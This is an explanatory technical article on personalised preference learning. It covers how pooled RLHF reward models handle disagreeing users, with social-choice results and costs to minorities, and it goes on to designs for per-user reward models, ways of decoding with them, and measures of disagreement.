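# Personalised preference learning: how user disagreement affects performance, and how personalisation can weaken safety

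## How one reward model is trained, and what it does with disagreement

Personalised preference learning is a group of methods that fit a language model to the preferences of individual users. Developers ordinarily pool many people's judgements and train one chat assistant on them. Whether personalisation is worth its drawbacks depends on how well that single model serves people who disagree.

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing until it can continue any passage plausibly, but at that point it is still a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which went through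 further training, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

An important part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing them. Next, people compare the model's replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

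### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt, two replies, and a record of which reply a person preferred. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that models learn from comparisons because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

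A reward model is a model that gives a reply a numerical score. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes in the prompt and the reply and puts out one number, r. To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

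The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is a problem for some of the proposed remedies.

Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. For one preference pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

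loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred reply scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The last step of RLHF maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the reply's score. The results are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, and when it is large, even a small lead in score can shift a lot of probability to the higher-scoring reply.

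The reward function r does not take into account who made the choice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice, which starts from records that carry a user's name, merges them by majority vote or a similar rule, and fits one function to the merged data. The result is a single reward model, also called the vanilla, global or aggregated reward model. This procedure assumes that everyone shares one reward, and that when two people choose differently the difference is noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption. The assumption does no harm for the many pairs where all users prefer the same reply because, as Dong and colleagues note, ordinary training captures that preference and there is nothing to personalise.

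### When users split

Take a single prompt with two replies, A and B. Sixty per cent of users always prefer A and forty per cent always prefer B. Nobody is unsure. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss over the pooled pairs is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The reward model scores A slightly above B. Its preference accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which it scores the preferred reply higher, comes to 60% overall, but no actual user gets 60%. The model is right every time for the people who like A and never for the people who like B.

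The gap would also be 0.41 if all users were identical and hesitant, each choosing A six times in ten. Pooled data of this kind therefore cannot show whether users firmly disagree or are all unsure, and neither can a model fitted to the data. Unanimity and an even split do produce different gaps, because unanimous pairs push the gap up without limit and an even split leaves it at zero. The claim in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish the two is too strong.

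A small gap in reward can still have a large effect. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A with odds of 1.5^β to 1. At β = 1, users see A 60% of the time, in proportion to its support. At β = 10, they see it 98% of the time, so people who prefer B rarely get the answer they like.

With two replies, the reward model gives the higher score to the one most users prefer, but with three, the majority's first choice can lose. For example, if 60% of users rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over C over A, and annotators compare every pair equally often, the model scores B highest, although most users prefer A.

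| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score (C set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the top score, although 60% of users prefer A to B. The fitted formula gives A only a 42% chance of beating B. B scores higher because every user prefers it to C, a reply that nobody ranks first.

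Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their average win rate against the alternatives, known as the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, the average win rate that the formula predicts for each reply must equal its average win rate in the data. In the example, the fitted chances of A beating B and C are 0.42 and 0.78, which average 0.60, the same as in the data. A reply's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the scores and the win rates put the replies in the same order. Versions of this identity are far older than language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to what they call hidden context, which is anything that influences a person's choice but that the reward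 model never receives as input, including who the person is.

The fitted model orders the replies B, A, C, which matches each group's preferences on two of three pairs. The order A, B, C would match the 60% on every pair and the 40% on only one, and its pooled accuracy would be higher, at 73% against 67%. So the single reward model gives up some overall accuracy and treats the two groups alike, a trade-off that no developer chose. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they repeat the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same pattern as a defect. In its example, three of five people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Red wins the count by 7 to 6, although most of the group put blue first.

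The ranking also depends on which replies are sampled for comparison, which is harder to defend. In the three-reply example, B comes first only while C makes up more than a fifth of the replies the developer samples. Below that share A comes first, even though no user's opinion has changed. Shirali and colleagues constructed a more extreme example for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Raising the share of a third reply from 2% to 4% of the samples reversed the order of the other two, and unlimited data would not help. This is a practical concern because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases can change the scores.

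The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would drop from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would come first.

The Borda theorem assumes that the data reflect the whole population's opinion on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that annotation rarely works this way. A second label doubles the cost, so most pairs have only one. They proved that, under this condition, the fitted reward model ranks first any reply that beats every other reply in the recorded comparisons. But that reply may not be the one that would win among users as a whole. In the three-reply example, the single label on A against B has a 40% chance of coming from the 40% group. A real reward model also has to generalise across thousands of similar prompts, and over those prompts the labels mix in roughly the proportions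 of the annotators. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda theorem also assumes the reward function can take any values. It is therefore safer to treat the Borda count as a description of how pooling tends to affect the ranking than as an exact prediction for a given system.

Xiao and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both show that if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the reward model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A ranks first and the model again agrees with the 40% on one pair in three.

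None of these rules accounts for how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the assistant mention it less. Poorer students lose information they need, while the majority gains only a little convenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can fix this in general from comparisons alone, because comparisons do not contain enough information to recover the average benefit of each reply. They also proved that the pooled ranking does agree with the average benefit if the differences between people amount to noise of the same shape for every reply.

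Hidden context can come from the instructions given to annotators as well as from the annotators themselves. In a public Anthropic dataset, half of the pairs record which reply was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the pooled model. They then trained a model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, and judged replies by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but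 it is direct evidence that pooling two standards can make a reward model less safe than training it on the safety standard alone.

### What a single reward costs a small group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the complaint about minorities into a theorem. They divide the population into groups and write η for the share of the feedback that a given group supplies. Pooled fitting, they show, recovers the average of the groups' choices weighted by those shares. The parameters of the pooled reward model must therefore differ from the ones that would suit the group by at least

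ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here ε measures how much the group's choices differ from everyone else's, and D bounds the size of the reward model's features. A further theorem extends the result to the finished language model. The reward that the group gets from the pooled model is lower than the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone, by at least a constant times ε(1 − η).

So the guaranteed loss grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is true in the sense that no amount of extra data closes the gap. The result does not give the size of the gap for any deployed system, because the constant depends on quantities that are hard to measure and the proof assumes a reward that is linear in its features. With only two groups, the bound is positive even for the majority, though smaller than for the minority.

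In their experiments, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two, and measured its accuracy for each group. The last column below is recalculated from their figures, with each group weighted by its size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average weighted by group size |
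|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

A developer who tested on users in the same proportions as the training data would see about 69% accuracy at both ends of the table, even though accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than random guessing.

Their alternative keeps one language model but changes its target, following the egalitarian rule in social choice theory that a society should improve the position of its worst-off members. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model on its assigned users' choices, and repeats until the assignments settle, which took four rounds in the experiments. Then, at every step of reinforcement learning, the developer finds the group that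 currently gets the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

With one pair of simulated groups mixed 10 to 1, a language model trained on the single reward beat the untuned model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. The max-min version won 57.5% and 60%. Two other pairs of groups gave similar results. GPT-4 was both annotator and judge, and there were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority's win rate under the single reward fell below 50% for all three pairs.

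*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training produces worse and worse replies for a minority as its share of the data shrinks, because the reward model for a tiny group has little to learn from. The paper proposes learning the traits that groups have in common from everyone's data. Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged but may change which group counts as the worst off. They proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards leads to the same best model for every set of scores that fits the data. Max-min training therefore needs an outside convention for comparing one group's scores with another's.

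### Whether one target is good enough

Gârbacea makes the broadest case against a single target, arguing that training on pooled preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The problem compounds when people differ on several things at once. If there were three independent 60/40 splits, for example over directness, formality and length, only 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. A model that followed the majority each time would give the other 78% something they did not want.

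The claim that averaging serves no one well combines two complaints. If users split 60 to 40 between two replies, pooling gives the majority exactly what it wants, and the complaint is about fairness. In other cases pooling picks a compromise that nobody likes much, and the complaint is about quality. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium length. Pooling narrowly ranks medium first, although either extreme would bring a higher average reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the fairness complaint and argues that the fault lies in the training objective itself, so corrections after deployment treat only symptoms.

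The case for a single target is mostly practical. It is simple and cheap, and hundreds of millions of people already use models trained this way, most of them apparently content. Separate models for each user would need more computing, more storage and more data from every person, and would bring new safety risks. A model that behaves the same way for everyone is also easier to audit. Gârbacea sets out these objections and replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that satisfaction figures hide the people for whom the model works badly. Small per-user add-ons have also become affordable, with one system serving thousands of them from a single graphics processor, and shared standards can survive if personalisation stays within common limits. However, users' lack of experience with personalised models is a reason to test them, not evidence that they would work better.

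Theorists have also asked whether the single target does well even on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the ratio between the best achievable average usefulness and what RLHF delivers. They found that it can grow exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry formula that governs how closely users' choices track usefulness. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the replies that annotators compare and the replies that the starting model produces. Without the mismatch, and with a cap on rewards, the ratio grows only in proportion to the parameter, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This supports the single target as a way to serve people on average, but it doesn't protect a small group, whose losses barely affect the average.

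Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a single model for everyone is sometimes the only option, because the system cannot tell who is using it, and sometimes the better one, because a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than taste. They also proved that no method can learn the average reward across types of user from anonymous comparisons. So even a developer who only wants the single model with the highest average reward has to keep some record of which choices came from the same person.

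## How a reward model is made personal

A personalised reward model gives reply y to prompt x a score r(x, y, u) that also depends on the user u. The Bradley–Terry formula is otherwise unchanged, so user u prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)). For the same two replies, the difference in scores can then be positive for one user and negative for another, which a pooled score cannot represent.

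A developer may have hundreds of thousands of preference pairs but only a handful from any one person, far too few to train a reward model from scratch. Most designs therefore train a shared model on everyone's data and personalise only a small part of it, though the size of that part varies.

### A separate model for each user

The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each user's pairs, with the same loss as before. Nobody else's choices enter the training, so this design would be hard to beat if every user supplied enough pairs. Dong and colleagues used such models, trained on about 100,000 pairs per user, as the upper bound in their tests on new users.

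No real person will label 100,000 pairs of responses. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a separate model for each user takes about 25 times as many answers from that user as a design with shared parts. Much of the extra data goes to teaching each model the same common preferences, such as preferring a relevant answer to an irrelevant one. Separate models also need more storage, since each model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

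A new user has no personal reward model until they have answered a large number of questions. Dong and colleagues tried two stopgaps. One used the model of the most similar existing user, and the other briefly fine-tuned the single reward model on the new user's preference pairs. Both performed much worse than a method designed to adapt to new users.

### A user label in the prompt

At the other extreme, the developer can train one model on everyone's preference pairs and put the user's ID in front of each prompt. All users share the whole network, and training has to link each ID to that user's preferences, so that changing the ID changes the score. The main advantage is that this needs no new architecture.

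But an ID is an arbitrary string, so what the model learns about user 4471 does not carry over to user 4472. An ID that never appeared in training carries no information, so the design has no built-in way to handle new users. It also relies on a few characters to reverse the model's judgement of a whole reply. On a synthetic data set whose users disagree about nearly every pair, Dong and colleagues found that this design failed to learn individual preferences and that more data did not help.

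A reward model can use a description of the user instead of an ID. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) list reward models conditioned on a written persona or on the Reddit group a person belongs to. These models can personalise scores for a new user immediately if they have a description, but only based on what it covers. Ordinary preference data does not include descriptions, and people cannot always put their preferences into words.

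### A learned embedding for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, replace the label with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. User i gets

e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is a generic embedding that everyone shares and o_i is the user's own offset. The reward model can use the embedding as a soft prompt, which sits in front of the text like a few extra words, except that the numbers match no real word. Alternatively, the embedding can serve as the last layer of the network, which multiplies the model's internal summary of the prompt and reply to give the score. In most of their experiments the soft prompt was ten "words" long. In a language model of the size they used, that comes to about 41,000 numbers per user, against 6 billion in the model itself.

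For one preference pair with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

loss = −α ln σ(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u)) − (1 − α) ln σ(r(x, y⁺, u₀) − r(x, y⁻, u₀))

Here u₀ stands for an unknown user, whose score depends only on the generic embedding. The first term trains the score of the person who made the choice. The second term trains the unknown user's score on the same pair, as in ordinary pooled training. The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. At α = 0 the result is a single reward model, and at α = 1 the loss uses only the personal scores.

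Suppose a minority user's own score favours the reply they chose by 2 points, while the generic score favours the other reply by 0.5. At α = 0.5 the loss is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.55. Nearly all of this loss comes from the generic term, so training on this pair mostly moves the generic embedding towards the minority's view, while training on the majority's pairs moves it back. The user's offset can still adapt to that user's preferences.

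The generic term matters because new users have no offset and get the generic score. Li and colleagues tested this with ten annotators, using a version of the loss that trains the language model directly. Accuracy for known annotators was slightly higher at α = 1 than at α = 0.5 (94% against 91%). For unseen annotators, accuracy fluctuated widely during training at α = 1 but was stable at α = 0.5, though no better than ordinary training would give. New users can get more personal results by supplying a written description, but turning their first few choices into an offset takes further training.

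A personalised model can take a preference further than the user would want. In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabelled the annotators of a summarisation data set so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the language model wrote longer summaries for the seven but ended its reply immediately for the three, leaving them with no summary. Li and colleagues count this as correct, and under the Bradley–Terry formula it is, because always picking the shorter reply implies a reward that keeps rising as replies get shorter. But few people who like short summaries want an empty one. The training pairs never included an empty summary, so they gave no evidence of where the preference stops.

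Li and colleagues also tried making each user's embedding a weighted mix of K shared ones, so that only K numbers are specific to each user. Five shared embeddings worked as well as a separate embedding for each user, but two worked much worse, even though the simulated annotators had only two kinds of preference.

### Shared features with personal weights

The same idea works on the score itself. The reward model produces several scores for each reply, called features, and each user has a weight for each feature:

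r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + …

All users share the feature function φ, and only the short list of weights w_u is personal. For example, two features might correspond to brevity and detail. Reply A is brief and has features (2, 0), and reply B is detailed and has (0, 2).

| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 83% |
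| User 2 | (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 17% |
| Averaged weights | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |

User 1 scores A 1.6 higher than B, which gives a probability of σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83 that User 1 prefers A. User 2 prefers B equally strongly. Averaging their weights gives A and B the same score, so a model with those weights predicts no preference between the replies, even though each user clearly has one.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) freezes an existing reward model and replaces its final layer, which outputs one number, with a layer that outputs B numbers. Training fits this layer together with each user's B weights, using all users' pairs. The loss averages over each user's pairs before summing across users, so someone who labelled a thousand pairs counts no more than someone who labelled ten. For a new user, the developer keeps the new layer fixed and fits only the B weights. This is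 ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer that a computer finds almost instantly.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same formula in a system called PReF, which is designed to learn the weights from as few questions as possible. A choice between A and B gives information only about the gap 2w₁ − 2w₂. A hundred more questions that trade brevity against detail would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but would not show how much the user cares about formality, for example. PReF therefore tracks which combinations of weights are still uncertain and generates the next pair of replies to differ along the most uncertain one. In their test, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

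*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers two related designs. The first scores a reply by its closeness to the user's ideal point in an abstract space where similar replies lie near each other. The second scores a reply by how well it matches a direction that depends on both the user and the prompt. In both designs, the user's point or direction is a weighted mix of K shared prototypes, so a new user needs only K weights. Bose and colleagues point out that the direction version is a special case of w_u · φ. The ideal-point version uses squared distance, and it also reduces to a weighted sum of fixed features after dropping a constant that cancels when two replies are compared. The weights on those features come from the position of the ideal point and are not the K mixing weights themselves.

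The systems also constrain the weights differently. LoRe and PAL require non-negative weights that sum to one, whereas PReF allows any weights but penalises large ones. In LoRe and PAL, a user cannot weight brevity negatively, so dislike of brevity needs its own feature. A decisive user and a hesitant user with the same tastes also cannot have different-sized gaps between their reward scores, unless one feature gives every response nearly the same score.

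Learning the features is harder than learning the weights. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does any reversible mixing of the features with a matching change to the weights. The learned features therefore may not match anything a person would name, but when Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label theirs, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Because features and weights are multiplied together, training can also settle on poor solutions that depend on the random starting point. PReF reduces this problem by starting from a standard matrix decomposition of the table of users and choices.

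That table needs several people to judge the same pair, which few data sets provide. PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by 1,500 people in 75 countries, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues filled in the table with choices made by a language model playing the users. They say that most existing data leave the learning problem ill-posed.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which learning the shared features efficiently requires users' weights, taken together, to cover every direction in the features that could change which reply is best for someone. In the example above, if every user had weights (1, 0.2), the data would reveal only the combination φ₁ + 0.2φ₂. No amount of data would then separate the effects of brevity and detail, and the model would score replies poorly for a newcomer who cared mostly about detail. Kang proves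 that when users are diverse enough, a simple learner's total shortfall stays bounded however long it runs. When they are not, the shortfall of every learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. The theorem implies that developers should recruit annotators who disagree, but it assumes that the true rewards have the form w_u · φ and that each user's best reply leads the next by a clear margin, neither of which is certain for real people.

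Asking a user more questions cannot reveal a preference that the features don't capture. If a user cares about rhyme but φ gives rhyming and plain replies the same feature values, the model scores both replies equally whatever weights it uses. Adding features lets the model represent more preferences, but estimating the weights then takes more answers. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain from using more than six features.

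### Inferring the user from a few choices

All the designs described so far fit parameters for each user, even if only a few weights. A developer can instead train one network to infer a user's preferences from their past choices, so that a new user needs no fitting.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with two networks that train together. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and reply into an embedding. The encoder takes in several of one user's preference pairs and puts out a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for the user's unseen tastes. The reward model then takes in a new reply together with a sample of z and gives the score r(x, y, z). Training maximises

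E[ln σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | the user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

The first part rewards a z that predicts the user's other choices, averaged over samples from the encoder's distribution q. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from a fixed standard distribution p(z). This term stops the encoder from assigning every user an isolated code, and keeps nearby values of z meaningful for users it was not trained on.

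A new user answers two to eight survey questions, and the encoder turns the answers into z, which immediately personalises the scores. Because q is a distribution, its spread also measures how uncertain the system still is about the user, and the developer can choose the questions expected to reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions. The method's weakness is that it compresses the answers into z. Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both found that variational preference learning gained little from additional answers, perhaps because z could hold no more information. Both groups were promoting a rival method, but they ran separate tests.

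Poddar and colleagues also found that rewards for different values of z came out on very different scales, a problem that affects every personal score. For instance, a user who always picks A ends up with a far larger reward gap than a user who has the same preference but chooses less consistently. Training a language model on both would push it much harder to raise the first user's reward. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace the raw score with the average probability that this user would prefer the reply to other replies. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and amounts to a Borda count with one voter.

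Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, avoid the compression. They train a separate small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which reads a sequence of examples, each an embedded reply with the preference score a group gave it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and split its examples, also at random, into m context examples and a remainder.
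2. Show the network the context examples with their scores, and the remaining replies without theirs.
3. Adjust the network to make the hidden scores as probable as possible.

The loss is −Σ ln p(y_i | x_1…x_n, y_1…y_m), summed over the hidden examples i = m+1 to n. The network learns the general task of predicting a new user's or group's preferences from a few examples, rather than the preferences of one group, so the method counts as meta-learning. Zhao and colleagues removed the position markers that transformers normally use, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Each hidden reply can draw on the context but not on the other hidden replies. The model adapts to a new user or group from a handful of examples, without retraining.

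Zhao and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys, where the replies were multiple-choice answers, each scored by the share of a group that chose it. This is very different from comparing two open-ended answers. When Dong and colleagues applied the method to preference pairs, it adapted to new users better than the other methods they tried, but it could not learn the data set where users disagree about nearly everything.

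### Reward models that write out their reasoning

The latest designs replace the score-producing network with a language model that explains its judgement in words. In *P-GenRM*, by Zhang, Lin and Wu, the model first analyses the user's persona from their history and stated preferences, then writes scoring criteria for the question, and finally scores each reply step by step. Because the criteria can change with the question, the model might reward brevity when a user asks about cooking and depth when the same user asks about medicine. A single fixed set of weights can do this only if the features themselves adapt to the prompt.

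P-GenRM clusters users into prototypes so that it can draw on similar users when a person has little history. At inference time, it samples several interpretations of the person's preferences in parallel and brings in the scoring schemes of similar users. This raised accuracy by about 3%, and even without it an 8-billion-parameter version beat 70-billion-parameter baselines.

The related system PersRM-R1 works from one or a few samples of the user's writing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built its training pairs without asking anyone for preferences. The preferred reply was another text by the same author, or one with a few synonyms swapped in, and the rejected reply came from a different author or a language model. A larger model then wrote out reasoning that led to a score for each reply. The smaller reward model first learned to imitate these examples, then trained with reinforcement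 learning, receiving a reward of +1 when it scored the author's own text higher, 0 when it did not, and −1 when its output was malformed.

This teaches the model to recognise how a person writes, which suits a tool that drafts emails in the user's voice. A person's writing is weaker evidence of what they like to read, since someone who writes long, rambling messages may want short answers. The model's written reasoning may also be unsound, because PersRM-R1 discarded examples whose verdict contradicted the label, and this filter doesn't check the argument behind the verdict. Writing several paragraphs to judge each reply also takes far more computation than producing a single number.

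### From a personal score to a personal answer

A personalised reward model only scores replies. The developer has to connect it to the language model that writes them before it can affect a conversation.

The direct way to personalise a language model is to tune a copy for each user, with that user's reward score, r_u, as the target in reinforcement learning. As with a single reward, the tuned copy gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·r_u), where β sets how strongly the score counts. Producing an answer takes no more compute than with the original model, but each user needs a training run and their own stored weights or add-on, and the copy must be retrained if their preferences change.

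Sharing parts across users also helps when training the language model. Bose and colleagues note that, with the formula w_u · φ, a developer can train B language models, one for each feature, and mix them according to the user's weights when answering. Li and colleagues train a single language model that takes the user embedding as input. Poddar and colleagues train a single model that takes z as input, though they demonstrated this step on simulated robots, not a chatbot.

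Reward-guided decoding leaves the language model's weights alone and changes how it picks each token, the word or piece of a word that it adds next. If s is the prompt and the text so far, and t is a candidate token, then

P_u(t | s) ∝ P₀(t | s) · e^(β·V_u(s + t))

P₀ is the starting model's probability, and V_u(s + t) is how well the finished reply is likely to score for user u if the model continues with t. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. In logarithms, each candidate's score is its log-probability under the starting model plus β times its value. The formula reproduces the tuned copy exactly if V_u is (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of e^(β·r_u) over all the ways the starting model might finish the reply.

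Suppose the starting model opens with "Briefly" 30% of the time and "First" 70% of the time. "Briefly" always leads to reply A from the earlier example, and "First" always leads to reply B. At β = 1, the weights of the two openings for user 1 are 0.30 × e^2.0 = 2.22 and 0.70 × e^0.4 = 1.04, so the chance of "Briefly" rises to 68%. With the same language model, it falls to 8% for user 2.

Systems cannot average over every possible ending, so they approximate. Some apply the reward model to the unfinished reply, although it was trained on finished ones. Others train a value model to predict the final score. If the value is the average final reward, shared features help again, because user u's value is w_u times the average features, so one value model with B outputs works for all users.

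Value-guided decoding adds computation at every step. Scoring 20 candidates for each token of a 300-token reply takes 6,000 evaluations, unless the value model can score many candidates in one pass. Xie and colleagues name this overhead and sensitivity to adversarial inputs as main obstacles to using the method at scale. Best-of-N is a cruder method that generates N complete replies and keeps the one with the highest personal score. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with models available only through a commercial interface. Shenfeld and colleagues used best-of-N with GPT-4 and value-guided decoding with an open model.

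The third way is to put the user's examples in the prompt and let the language model infer the user's taste from them, without a personal score. Eight past preference pairs with replies of 300 tokens each add about 5,000 tokens to every request. A long history will not fit, so the system has to select which examples to include, and results can depend heavily on that selection and on the wording around the examples.

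| Method | To set up a user | Extra work for each reply | Access to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned copy | A training run and stored weights | Almost none | Its weights |
| Reward-guided decoding | A few answers, to fit the score | Scoring candidates at every token | Its token probabilities |
| Best-of-N | A few answers, to fit the score | N full replies and N scores | Its replies only |
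| Examples in the prompt | Nothing beyond saving the examples | Reading the examples again | Its replies only |

Tuning takes computation up front but serves all of a user's later conversations, so it suits heavy users with stable tastes. For someone who asks a question a week, putting examples in the prompt takes far less computation. Reward-guided decoding takes the most computation per reply, but a developer can change the user's weights or lower β to zero in the middle of a conversation without retraining. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, with language models as judges, it also beat instructions that users had written for themselves.

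## How the gain from personalising depends on how much users disagree

A personal reward model takes extra data, storage or computation, and it can improve on a shared model only for preference pairs where users choose differently. Dong and colleagues tested how closely the gain follows disagreement by running eight methods on three data sets with very different levels of user disagreement. The reward models they trained themselves started from LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023.

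P-SOUPS is a synthetic data set in which replies vary on three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style). Each dimension has two opposite preferences, and a language model wrote replies to suit different combinations of them. TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had judged the most. The eight "users" in Personal-LLM are existing reward models, and each one's preferred reply is whichever it scores higher.

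### Measuring disagreement

Dong and colleagues use five measures to describe a data set. The disagreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which at least one user chooses differently from the others. A pair is highly controversial if at least 30% of users go against the majority. A user's agreement with the majority is the share of pairs on which they chose the same reply as most users, and anyone below 50% counts as a minority user. Consistency is how reliably a person would make the same choice again. The room for personalisation is the gap between a single reward model's accuracy and the users' consistency, since no model can predict choices the person would not repeat.

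| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 synthetic personas | 5 people | 8 reward models |
| Preference pairs | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Disagreement rate | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Highly controversial pairs | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Agreement with the majority vote, lowest to highest user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Consistency | 100% | unknown | 100% |
| Room for personalisation | 51 points | up to 26 points | 26 points |

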